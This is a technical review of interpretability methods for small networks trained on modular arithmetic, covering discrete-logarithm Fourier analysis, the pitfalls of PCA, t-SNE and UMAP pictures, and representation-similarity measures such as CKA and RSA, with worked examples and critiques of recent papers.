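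Discrete logarithms can also explain the cosine bias. The logarithm of −1 is exactly half the cycle, so a and −a are half a cycle apart. A wave with an even frequency has the same value at both, so in the ordinary order it is symmetric and contains only cosines. A wave with an odd frequency has opposite values at the two and contains only sines. In the multiplication version of the three-frequency example, each ordinary frequency has a cosine energy of 4 (from frequencies 2 and 8) and a sine energy of 2 (from frequency 47). Furuta and colleagues' result therefore suggests that even frequencies would dominate if their networks' embeddings were put in discrete-log order. Anyone who has the trained networks could check this.

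Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, had already reordered trained weights by discrete logarithm. (Nguyen lists them among researchers who used only the ordinary transform, which is a mistake.) They built on Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, who gave explicit formulas for weights that solve many modular tasks. Their formula for multiplication sets the weight from number i to hidden unit k to a multiple of

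cos(2π σ(k) log i / (p − 1) + ψₖ),

where σ(k) is the unit's frequency and ψₖ a random starting angle. They also trained a two-layer network without attention on half of the multiplication table modulo 97. After reordering, the weights of its individual units were close to single waves.

In the formula, each unit has one frequency, but together the units cover all frequencies. A spectrum summed over the whole network would therefore be flat even in discrete-log order. Because a flat spectrum does not always mean that the order is wrong, it helps to measure each unit's spectrum separately as well.

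Nguyen found something sparser in a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. The measurements come from the same trained network, with the numbers in two different orders:

| Measure | Numerical order | Discrete-log order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequency strengths | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies more than five times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
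| MLP units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a unit's energy at its top frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single frequency dominates. It is 0.95 for the three-frequency example in the right order. Nguyen's value is lower partly because the other 52 frequencies are weak but not zero.

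The four strong frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56, and the constructed example uses the first three. Frequency 56 alternates between +1 and −1 along the discrete logarithms, so it separates squares modulo 113 from non-squares. Adding it to the three circles at equal strength would widen the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer from 0.23 to 0.87.

These labels depend on the generator. With 27 instead of 3, the same embedding would have the frequencies 6, 24, 29 and 56. The strengths would stay the same, so readers can compare the number of peaks between papers, but they can compare the positions only if the papers use the same generator.

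Three circles take up two directions each and one alternating wave takes up one, for a total of seven. Nguyen reports an effective rank of 10.3, which is roughly consistent with this because effective rank also counts weaker directions.

In follow-up experiments, Nguyen found four to seven key frequencies for each of ten primes from 59 to 113. Across random seeds for modulus 113, about 80% of the networks showed the pattern, with Gini coefficients from 0.45 to 0.61. Nguyen does not explain what the other 20% learned.

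### Peaks that no one has removed

The evidence for this "Discrete-Log Clock" is observational, since Nguyen reports no ablation. Nanda and colleagues had the same kind of evidence but also ran ablations. Ablation matters because a frequency can be strong in the embedding and still contribute little to the answer. In their model, the embedding had six strong frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five.

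An ablation could test the proposed algorithm. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 are all even, so their waves have the same values at c and at 113 − c, and only frequency 47 distinguishes the two. If the network computes its scores from these four frequencies, removing 47 from the logits should leave each answer tied with its negative, and the network should get about half of the products right. A much smaller or larger drop in accuracy would be evidence against the algorithm.

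A missing peak is also inconclusive. Furuta and colleagues froze random embeddings, which have no strong frequencies in any natural order, and the networks still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication. Any structure the tasks required had to form in later layers, so an analysis of the embedding alone would have missed it.

Nguyen also didn't compare the discrete-log order with random orders. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, did so with 60 two-layer transformers trained on multiplication, 20 for each of the primes 59, 97 and 113. For each unit in the first MLP, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all pairs with the same product to get one value per answer. A score measured how many units had the same strongest frequency, from about 0 at chance to 1 if they all agreed. Sivasankar kept the activations fixed and changed only the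 order of the answers.

In all 60 networks, the score reached 0.5 earlier in discrete-log order than in numerical order or in the average of 20 random orders. Part of this lead existed before training. Modulo 97, the top 5% of untrained networks scored above 0.24 in discrete-log order but only above 0.05 in numerical order. Sivasankar suspects that averaging over equal products creates some of the pattern even without training. With the threshold instead set the same amount above the untrained level for each order, the score still reached its threshold first in discrete-log order in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime.

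The same bias cannot explain Nguyen's embedding spectrum, because the rows of an untrained embedding are independent random draws, so no order of the numbers is special before training. For measures that average over answers, however, untrained networks are a better baseline than random noise.

Part of a real pattern can also show up in a wrong order. In an artificial layer where all units had the same frequency, Sivasankar's score was 1 in discrete-log order and still had a median of 0.40 in random orders. A high score also doesn't show that the layer matters much. In an earlier experiment on addition, removing this MLP lowered accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. Sivasankar has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version, that this kind of agreement between units causes grokking.

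### Composite moduli and polynomials

The discrete logarithm works for a prime modulus because every nonzero number has an inverse, but with a composite modulus some nonzero numbers have none. Modulo 6, for example, multiplying by 3 sends 1, 3 and 5 all to 3, and no further multiplication can recover the original number. So no single reordering can turn the whole multiplication table into an addition table.

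*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11). It sorts the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class, multiplication is reversible. Modulo 6, for example, 2 and 4 form a class in which 4 acts as 1, since 4 × 2 = 2 and 4 × 4 = 4. Each class therefore has its own Fourier transform, although the larger classes need several logarithms per number because the powers of a single number don't cover the whole class.

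| Greatest common divisor with 165 | Numbers in class | Key frequencies | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% |

The large classes provide better evidence because, in a class with only seven frequencies, any four would hold 57% of the energy even if it were spread evenly, and choosing the strongest four would raise the share. Chen and colleagues left out the three smallest classes for a similar reason.

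They also predicted the logits from waves at the key frequencies. The waves explained the least variance, 71%, for products in the largest class, so something else must contribute there. They describe their evidence as only correlational and plan to add ablations. The method requires a modulus with no repeated prime factor. Modulo 4, for instance, 2 × 2 = 0, so the class containing only 2 is not closed under multiplication.

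For polynomials, a suitable basis exists when the operation can be written as h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), where g₁, g₂ and h can be any functions modulo p. Doshi and colleagues proposed, without proof, that networks generalise on operations of this form. Multiplication is one example, with logarithms as g₁ and g₂ and the corresponding exponential as h. Their two-layer networks reached 100% test accuracy on (4a + b²)³ modulo 97, but only 2.27% after they added the term ab. The results were less clear-cut for (5a³ + 2b⁴)² − b, where accuracy was 72% modulo 97 and under 3% modulo 23.

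When the form is known, it also suggests which waves to look for. For a² + b², these are waves in a², such as cos(2πka²/97). With the values of a in their ordinary order, these waves too have equal energy at every frequency, and they contain only cosines because a and −a have the same square. Furuta and colleagues found a cosine-biased embedding for a² + b², much like the one for multiplication. The two operations can therefore look alike in the ordinary Fourier spectrum of the embedding as well as in the singular values. In Furuta and colleagues' networks, the map to the logits helped to separate the two operations, since it had few frequencies for a² + b² and all of them for multiplication.

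Operations outside this form may have no suitable waves. Furuta and colleagues found no sparse pattern in the embedding for a² + ab + b², but the network, trained on 30% of the table, had failed to generalise. The flat Fourier spectrum therefore doesn't show whether the analyst chose the wrong basis or the network never learned a rule.

### Searching for an order

An analyst who doesn't know the operation, tries many orders and keeps the one with the sharpest peaks can produce a wave from pure noise. Arranging 112 random values from a normal distribution so that they rise steadily to the largest and then fall puts about 90% of their energy at frequency 1, compared with an average of under 2% in a random order. A set of 112 values has so many possible orders that some will always give sharp peaks.

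A single ordering of the embedding's rows can't produce peaked spectra in many unrelated columns at once. The analyst can therefore guard against spurious peaks by choosing the order using half of the columns and computing the spectrum on the other half. If the columns are independent noise, the second half's spectrum stays flat. Testing the same ordering rule on networks trained with other seeds or primes is stricter, because it also guards against quirks of one training run.

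Nguyen's result is fairly safe from this objection, even without a random-order control. The discrete-log order depends only on the prime and the choice of generator, and switching among the 48 generators modulo 113 relabels the frequencies without changing their strengths. Ordering by discrete log also produced peaks for ten different primes.

Random orders make a useful comparison, but a supposedly wrong order may be partly right. Sivasankar also trained networks to add pairs of numbers component by component, modulo 5, and initially used the dataset's own order, which listed the pairs row by row, as a wrong basis. Many of the correct waves are still perfect waves in that order, so the control had little chance of failing as a wrong basis should.

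## Pictures in two dimensions: PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

A scatter plot with one point per number may show whether the network has arranged the numbers in a line, in clusters or on a ring. Unlike Fourier analysis, it doesn't require the analyst to choose an order for the numbers first. But an embedding may have 128 dimensions and a page has only two, so the plot loses some information. Principal component analysis (PCA) drops all but a few directions. Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours and distort most of the other distances.

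### Principal component analysis

PCA subtracts the average vector from every row of the embedding matrix and applies the singular value decomposition to the result. It then plots each number at its coordinates along the first two directions, so the picture includes some of the information in U that the spectrum leaves out. Because the plot omits the other directions, two points can look closer together than they are, but never further apart.

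In the three-frequency example, all six singular values are equal, so the first two PCA components capture only a third of the variance, and a program may return any mixture of the three circles. If it returned the circle with frequency 8, the 112 numbers would fall on only 14 points.

### Rings, lines and clusters

Trained networks often give clearer pictures. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) applied PCA to networks that had learned modular operations, including addition and multiplication. The first two components showed a rough circle. Later pairs showed more circles, which together form a helix that closes on itself.

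Addition and multiplication can share this shape because only the order of the numbers around the circle differs. Park, Kim and Kim (2024) wrote out both arrangements in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* and pointed out that the numbers can also wind around the circle k times instead of once, provided that k shares no factor greater than 1 with the length of the cycle. This changes which numbers are neighbours.

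The circle usually becomes visible late in training. In Hwang and Park's account, a network first memorises its training pairs, then its answers become consistent with rules such as a + b = b + a, and only then do the embeddings settle into a visible shape. Accuracy on unseen pairs became perfect as the answers became consistent, so a shapeless PCA picture doesn't show that a network has failed to generalise. Adding a penalty for breaking these rules sped up generalisation more than penalties that favour simpler embeddings did. Their proof that the rules of addition force a closed helix assumes that the numbers lie on a continuous one-dimensional shape with its own addition, which is already close to assuming a circle.

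Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, found more varied shapes in a simpler network. It has no attention: it adds the vectors of the two input numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and scores the possible answers. Its starting weights are very small. After 100 passes through the data, the PCA pictures for three operations on ordinary whole numbers, without a modulus, were:

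| Operation | Arrangement of the numbers |
|---|---|
| a + b | In order of size |
| \|a − b\| | In order |
| a × b | In clusters such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 16}, {3, 6, 12} and {5, 10, 20} |

For multiplication, numbers that differ only by factors of 2 cluster together. One explanation is that these numbers have many products in common. If the second number runs from 1 to N, 3 and 6 share about half of their possible products, while 2 and 6 share only a third.

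Yao and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by listing, for each number, the probability of every answer when that number is an input. PCA of these lists gave almost the same pictures as PCA of the embeddings. At this stage, the pictures reflect statistics of the training data and don't necessarily show how the network calculates. In the pictures for addition, odd and even numbers later separated, which the probability lists don't predict.

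For modular addition, every number has the same probability list, since all answers are equally likely whichever number comes first. At first, the embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction and the network didn't learn the task. Later they formed a ring in which each number was followed by the one 19 larger (1, 20, 39 and so on). Park and colleagues described this kind of reordering.

### Parity, divisors and averaged pictures

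*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) used PCA to explain why some tasks are easier to learn together. The researchers trained small transformers on nested expressions with operations such as maximum, median, modular addition and modular multiplication. Training on addition and multiplication together reduced the network size needed to learn addition by a factor of about 3.6, but only when the modulus was not prime.

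For each network with over 90% accuracy, they made a table of the cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling to length 1) between every two number vectors. They averaged these tables over networks of different sizes and applied PCA to the average to make their pictures. Odd and even numbers separated clearly for multiplication modulo 20 and for the combination of addition and multiplication. Addition alone gave only weak structure.

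The averaging could have caused that last result. Suppose every addition network arranges the numbers in a perfect circle, but with its own frequency k. The similarity between a and b is then cos(2πk(a − b)/n), where n is the modulus. Averaged evenly over all frequencies from 1 to n − 1, this is −1/(n − 1) for every pair of different numbers, so the circles disappear from the average. Parity can survive the averaging because the odd and even numbers are the same two groups in every network. Plotting the addition networks one at a time would show whether they lack structure.

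To measure clusters, Both and colleagues grouped the numbers by their remainder after division by a candidate d, found the centre of each group, and divided the distance between centres by the spread within groups. For multiplication, this separation score was high for divisors of 42 and 45 and low for the prime modulus 43. But the score uses the leading principal components, so, like the picture, it can miss structure outside them. It also groups numbers by remainder, so it would miss a circle in discrete-log order, which Nguyen found for a prime modulus.

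A control experiment replaced the addition table modulo 26 with a randomly shuffled one that still gave a + b and b + a the same answer. Training on maximum and median helps with real addition but made the shuffled version harder to learn. Both and colleagues take this as evidence that the easier tasks teach the network about the order and parity of numbers, which is useless for a shuffled table. The pictures are less clear, because the main text reports no parity separation for shuffled addition, while an appendix caption describes the third and fourth components as almost separating odd from even numbers. Since the shuffled table has no parity rule, this near-separation shows how easy it is to find a pattern when looking through several components.

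Both and colleagues also trained networks on addition and multiplication together and then gradually switched to addition alone. These networks exceeded 95% accuracy, compared with about 15% for networks of the same size trained only on addition. They call this a causal test of the embedding structure. The result shows that the earlier training helps, but all the weights carried over, so the benefit may not come from the parity clusters.

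### How t-SNE works

PCA can only rotate the vectors and drop directions. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 to preserve neighbourhoods that no flat projection can show. It starts by turning distances into probabilities. If d(a,b) is the distance between the vectors of a and b, the probability that a picks b as its neighbour is

p(b|a) = exp(−d(a,b)²/2σₐ²) / Σ exp(−d(a,c)²/2σₐ²),

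where the sum runs over all numbers c other than a. The width σₐ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance, and each point has its own.

The user sets these widths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, often between 5 and 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the entropy of a point's neighbour probabilities. This is the same calculation as for effective rank, and it gives an effective number of neighbours. For example, a point on the four-point circle has two neighbours at squared distance 2 and one at squared distance 4. With σ² = 1/2, their probabilities are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the perplexity is 2.4. The program adjusts each point's width until its perplexity matches the chosen value, so points in sparse regions get larger widths. It then averages p(b|a) and p(a|b) and divides by the number of points, which gives one value p(a,b) for each pair.

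The next step places every point on the page, usually at random, and calculates similar probabilities there. If yₐ is the position of a on the page,

q(a,b) = (1 + |yₐ − y_b|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |y_c − y_d|²)⁻¹,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different points. The function (1 + distance²)⁻¹ is the Student-t kernel, the source of the "t" in the name. It falls much more slowly than the exponential. The function exp(−d²) drops to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of about 2.1, but the Student-t kernel does so only at about 9.9. Points that are moderately far apart in the original space therefore end up very far apart on the page. This leaves room for close neighbours, which a plane would otherwise lack, since a point can have many more equally distant neighbours in 128 dimensions than in two.

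Finally, the program moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

Σ p(a,b) ln(p(a,b)/q(a,b)).

True neighbours placed far apart on the page have a large p and a small q, which adds a lot to this sum, but distant points placed close together add little directly because their p is small. The picture therefore shows which points are close more reliably than it shows how far apart the others are. The program can also settle on different arrangements from different random starts, and some versions start from the PCA picture instead.

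UMAP first links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, giving each link a weight that depends on how much further away that neighbour is than the closest one. It then arranges the points in two dimensions by minimising a loss with one term that pulls linked points together and another that pushes unlinked points apart.

### One cloud, two sets of labels

t-SNE uses the distances between vectors but not their labels. Assigning the same vectors to different numbers doesn't change the probability for each pair of vectors, so t-SNE produces the same cloud of points if each vector starts in the same position. The addition and multiplication versions of the three-frequency example therefore look identical until someone labels or colours the points.

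The choice of colours matters even for one version. The squared distance between two positions that are δ apart is

6 − 2 cos(2π·2δ/112) − 2 cos(2π·8δ/112) − 2 cos(2π·47δ/112).

In the addition version, the nearest neighbours of a number a are a + 55 and a + 57, counting modulo 112, at a squared distance of 0.46. The next nearest are a + 2 and a − 2, at 1.74. The number a + 1 is at 3.96, and 24 other numbers are closer to a than it is.

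Starting from 1, repeatedly adding 57 gives 58, 3, 60, 5 and so on, visiting all 112 numbers before returning to 1. Every step has the same length, so the numbers form an exact ring. Colours that run from light for 1 to dark for 112 would hide the ring, because neighbours on it are about half the colour scale apart. Colouring each even number by its own value and each odd number by its value plus 56, modulo 112, makes the colours change smoothly around the ring. In the multiplication version, the same rule works for the discrete logarithms.

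Whether t-SNE would draw a clean ring depends on the perplexity. The squared distance between numbers 13 steps apart on the ring is 2.05, less than the 3.55 between numbers three steps apart. With a perplexity of about 4, each number's main neighbours are those one or two steps away. A higher perplexity also counts points from another part of the ring as neighbours, so the ring may fold or coil.

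### Cluster sizes, gaps and false clusters

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) applies t-SNE to data with a known shape and shows several ways the plots can mislead. Two clusters came out about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out. This happens because t-SNE gives every point the same effective number of neighbours, set by the perplexity, whether the region around it is sparse or dense. Gaps between clusters often did not match the true distances, and a perplexity that showed those distances well for small clusters did not work when the clusters had more points. With a perplexity of 2, random points from a single cloud appeared to form distinct clusters.

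*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that a t-SNE picture can't reliably show how strongly the original data are clustered. The three-frequency example illustrates why. Moving each of the 112 numbers' vectors 10 units along an extra dimension of its own adds 200 to the squared distance between every two numbers. In the formula for p(b|a), this multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities and the picture stay the same.

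The vectors themselves change a great deal. Before the change, a + 1 is 2.9 times as far from a as a + 57 is. Afterwards it is only 1.009 times as far, so all the numbers are almost equally distant from one another. The effective rank rises from 6 to about 111.8, which would be immediately visible in a spectrum.

This insensitivity can also help. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can reveal a faint pattern under the noise, although the picture doesn't show how faint the pattern is.

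### Carries in a language model

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on the same data. They asked Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, to add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. For the fifth digit of each answer, they recorded the final layer's 2,560-entry vector, which the model then turns into a choice of digit.

Their UMAP picture, made with 300 neighbours and cosine distance, had ten large clusters, one for each digit the model produced. Each cluster contained three strands, one each for a carry of 0, 1 or 2 from the columns to the right. Wrong answers were mostly in the sparse areas between clusters or strands. PCA showed only the ten digit clusters, and its first two components accounted for about 18% of the variance. The t-SNE picture showed both the clusters and the strands.

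The ten clusters are unsurprising, because the model chooses the digit directly from these vectors. The strands are more informative, but they could reflect either the carry or the last digit of the column sum. For a correct answer, the digit is the column sum plus the carry, modulo 10, so within a single digit's cluster, sorting by carry is the same as sorting by the last digit of the column sum.

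Wen and colleagues also calculated trustworthiness, a score that falls when points are neighbours in the picture but not in the original space. With 50 neighbours, it was 0.863 for PCA, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.995 for UMAP. High scores are evidence for the strands, which are a local pattern, but not for conclusions about the distances between digit clusters. The score also does not penalise a picture for separating points that are neighbours in the original space.

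The strongest evidence came from distances measured in all 2,560 dimensions. Wen and colleagues calculated a carry potential for each problem, which is the value of the columns to the right, in units of the current column, before rounding down. A potential of 1.51, for example, gives a carry of 1. Among problems whose column sums had the same last digit, they measured the cosine distance from each vector to the average vector for one carry. As the potential rose, this distance fell and then rose. The pattern held for most column sums, with exceptions near 8 and 9, where a carry takes the digit from 9 to 0.

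They then moved individual vectors along the line between two such averages. In the four cases they describe, answers near a boundary changed after a push of about 0.1 or 0.3, while answers farther away needed about 0.5. Four cases only illustrate the effect, but this result, like the distance measurements, doesn't rely on UMAP.

### A circle of ten digits

Li (2026), a different Li from the author of the GPT-2 study, draws a much stronger conclusion from a t-SNE picture in *Mahalanobis-Based Multi-Head Attention for Complex State Propagation*. Unlike a standard transformer, the network stores its state in complex numbers, which it can rotate, and compares states by distance. One of its tasks is to evaluate nested expressions modulo 9 and then copy them out. In the picture, the embeddings of the digits 0 to 9 form a nearly perfect circle in numerical order, which Li calls strong evidence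 that the network has learned the cyclic structure of arithmetic modulo 9.

The digits 0 and 9 are the same number modulo 9, so they should share a position on a circle for arithmetic modulo 9, where each step turns 40 degrees. Ten separate, evenly spaced digits would be 36 degrees apart, which fits arithmetic modulo 10 better.

The copying task complicates this prediction because the network has to distinguish 0 from 9 to reproduce an expression, so their vectors can't be identical. They could still be close together in the directions used for arithmetic and differ in another direction. We can test this by measuring the distance between 0 and 9 in the full space. If it is much smaller than the distance between neighbours such as 0 and 1, this supports a cycle of nine. If it is about the same, a cycle of ten is more likely. If it is the largest distance between any two digits, the digits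 may lie along a line in order of size, which t-SNE can bend until its ends almost meet.

The numerical order is probably not an accident. Ten points can follow one another around a circle in 181,440 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, so random labels would rarely produce this one. The order suggests that the network has learned something about the sequence of the digits, which is much less than learning arithmetic modulo 9. The network got only about half of the arithmetic task right. Li doesn't report a perplexity, random seed or control for the picture. With ten points, the perplexity can't exceed 9, and close to that limit every digit counts almost equally as a neighbour of every other.

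### Checks on a picture

It helps to repeat a t-SNE or UMAP picture with several random starts and several perplexities or neighbour counts, because a cluster that appears in only one version may be an artefact. A stable picture can still mislead, since the extra directions in the example above leave it unchanged whatever the perplexity or random start.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a coloured pattern could easily be due to chance. The analyst keeps the points fixed, reassigns the colours at random many times, and counts how often a random colouring scores as well as the real one. The test is especially important for small sets of numbers. If no three of ten points lie on a line, a straight line can separate 92 of the 1,024 possible two-colour patterns. Plotting every pair among five principal components gives the analyst ten chances to find such a line.

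The score should use the full vectors and not their positions on the page. For a suspected order, one simple choice is the average squared distance between consecutive numbers. In the three-frequency example it gives:

| Version | Order tested | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | By size | 3.96 |
| Addition | Around the ring | 0.46 |
| Multiplication | By size | 6.05 |
| Multiplication | By discrete logarithm | 3.96 |
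| Multiplication | Around the ring | 0.46 |

Random orders average 6.05 and typically vary by about 0.2. Ordering the multiplication version's vectors by the size of their numbers also gives exactly 6.05, so by this measure the vectors show no trace of size. In the addition version, even ordering by size gives a result far below the random average, although a coloured picture might look random.

An order read off the picture needs a further test on another network, as does an order chosen to sharpen a Fourier spectrum. A rule such as "each neighbour is 57 larger" predicts the order only in networks with the same frequencies. Other random seeds may lead to different frequencies and therefore a different step. The more general prediction is that some fixed step will give a ring. To make the comparison with shuffled labels fair, the shuffled labels should go through the same search over steps.

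## Measures of similarity between two representations

Judging by eye whether two pictures show the same arrangement is unreliable. Similarity measures score how closely two networks' arrangements of the numbers agree. The analyst doesn't have to guess an order or a basis, but must match each vector in one network to a vector in the other, usually by pairing the vectors for the same number.

### RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance

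Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network, it lists the distance between the representations of every pair of numbers, so 112 numbers give 6,216 distances. The score is the correlation between the two networks' lists. The representations can differ in dimension, because each distance is measured within a single network.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommended a related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be two embedding matrices with matching rows, after subtracting the average row from each. Linear CKA is

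CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, read as long lists of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1.

The Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

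d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YR‖,

where R can be any rotation or reflection. A distance of 0 means that the two shapes are identical.

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance do not change when a representation is rotated or reflected, or when it is shifted, provided the vectors are centred first. The exception is that rotation can change versions of RSA that compare the pattern of entries in two vectors instead of their distance. Overall size does not affect RSA or CKA, and it does not affect Procrustes distance if the representations are first rescaled to the same size. Stretching a representation along a single direction can change all three measures.

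Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores stretching and every other invertible linear change. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property gives the same score to all embeddings whose vectors are linearly independent. The embedding vectors for 112 numbers can be linearly independent in 128 dimensions, and CCA then gives a trained embedding the same score as a random one.

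Ignoring rotation makes sense for networks trained separately, since their axes have no shared meaning, but within one network it can hide a real difference. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Gemma4-12B as it solved the same sums from text and from images. They found the directions that control the answer in one format and reused them in the other. On average, the reused directions had only 53.2% of the effect of directions learned for the second format, but rotating and rescaling them raised this to 91.4%. RSA and CKA would give the same score whether the directions were identical or rotated. Juan and colleagues add that two representations can also look alike only because the model is preparing to output the same digits in both cases.

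### Scores for the three-frequency example

The columns of the three-frequency embedding already average zero, and XᵀX is 56 times the identity matrix, so ‖XᵀX‖ = 56√6. Suppose a second network for addition modulo 112 also has three circles of radius 1. Waves with different frequencies have an inner product of zero, so only shared frequencies contribute to the numerator, and each adds 2 × 56². If the networks share m frequencies,

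CKA = (m × 2 × 56²) / (6 × 56²) = m/3.

The table compares the example with several other embeddings. The RSA column uses squared distances.

| Second embedding | CKA | RSA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three frequencies shared | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two shared | 0.67 | 0.65 | 15.0 |
| One shared | 0.33 | 0.30 | 21.2 |
| None shared | 0 | −0.06 | 25.9 |
| Same vectors in random order, on average | 0.05 | 0 | about 23 |

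The last row's CKA is exactly 6/111. Each embedding's columns span six directions in the 111-dimensional space of patterns that average zero over the numbers. After a random reordering, on average 6/111 of the squared length of a pattern from one embedding lies within the other's six directions.

Two networks can therefore add perfectly and still score 0, so a low score doesn't show that their tasks or algorithms differ. A score of 0 is lower than we would expect from a random order, where scores typically vary by only about 0.01 around the average. A random arrangement contains a little of every frequency and overlaps slightly with any other embedding, but clean waves with different frequencies don't overlap. In this example, a score of exactly 0 is a sign that both embeddings consist of waves in the same order. Noise and weak frequencies would make that sign less clear in a trained network.

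Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match the layers of image classifiers trained from different random starts. Networks have more freedom in how they learn modular addition, because many sets of frequencies solve the task equally well. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt report in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that even for ordinary deep networks, common measures often give conflicting results about whether different random starts lead to similar representations.

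### Scores for random vectors

CKA scores also depend on the number of dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random matrices. If both have N rows and P columns, it simplifies to P/(P + N + 1). For 112 numbers, this gives 0.05 with six columns, close to the exact value for a random order, and 0.53 with 128 columns. Two untrained embeddings with 128 columns can therefore score higher than two cleanly structured addition embeddings, which score 0.

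Murphy and colleagues recommend debiased CKA, a corrected version that averages about zero for unrelated data and can be negative. In the three-frequency example, it gives the same values as the RSA column. The team tested both versions by comparing image-recognition networks with human brain recordings. Ordinary CKA gave similar scores before and after they shuffled the recordings so that responses no longer matched their images. Debiased CKA fell to zero on the shuffled data. On the unshuffled data, it gave a small positive similarity for fMRI recordings and none for MEG.

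### One function, many geometries

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much the geometry of the hidden representation in a two-layer linear network can vary while the output stays the same. For an input x, the hidden representation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation but not the output. In one demonstration, the hidden vectors of the items in a small classification task form the outline of an elephant, and the network still classifies every item correctly.

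Braun and colleagues then asked which requirements would determine the geometry. If a network only has to solve the task, its table of inner products can take almost any form. Requiring the smallest possible weights leaves only one table, which the training data determine. A different table generally results, again only one, if the network must instead minimize a combination of hidden activity and output weights. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have an imperfect RSA score even if one meets the first of these requirements and the other meets the second.

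Robustness to noise in the weights restricts the geometry in this way because it selects the solutions with the smallest combination of hidden activity and output weights. Good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. The proofs cover only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found that the hidden geometry can also vary in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image.

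Weight decay can't push all modular addition networks towards the same geometry, because modular addition has a symmetry. If a + b = c modulo 113, then 3a + 3b = 3c as well. Renaming every number a as 3a therefore turns a network that adds correctly into another one whose weights have exactly the same size. Unless the first network uses all frequencies equally, the second generally has different key frequencies. Weight decay depends only on the size of the weights, so it penalises both networks by the same amount.

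Scores can also fall when two embeddings share their frequencies. If one of the three circles in the example becomes ten times as large in one network, CKA with the original drops from 1 to 0.59, although later weights could undo the change. Duplicated and redundant features can also change the score, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes removing all these differences before calculating it.

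### Strong features dominate the score

High scores can also be misleading. Two addition networks that share only one of their three frequencies have a CKA of 0.9998 if, in both networks, the shared frequency's circle has ten times the radius of the others.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found such an imbalance in small networks trained to compute two features from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is addition modulo 2. The networks computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to the 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues.

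The hard feature still affected the output. Moving the vectors along its direction flipped the network's answer to the hard question for every test input and left the easy answers unchanged unless the move was extremely large. Because the hard feature took up so little of the variance, flipping its answer took a smaller move than for the easy feature.

The imbalance came partly from the order of learning, since it shrank when the networks learned the hard feature first. It also arose because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another. Networks do not always represent the easier feature more strongly. In one experiment with images, networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

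The 2024 paper then used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features, with five random seeds per pair. Two networks that both computed sums modulo 2 looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave similar results to ordinary distance. A ranking by similarity can therefore put networks with the same task further apart than networks with different tasks. The result doesn't transfer directly to embeddings for modular addition, because these networks receive separate binary inputs instead of one symbol per number.

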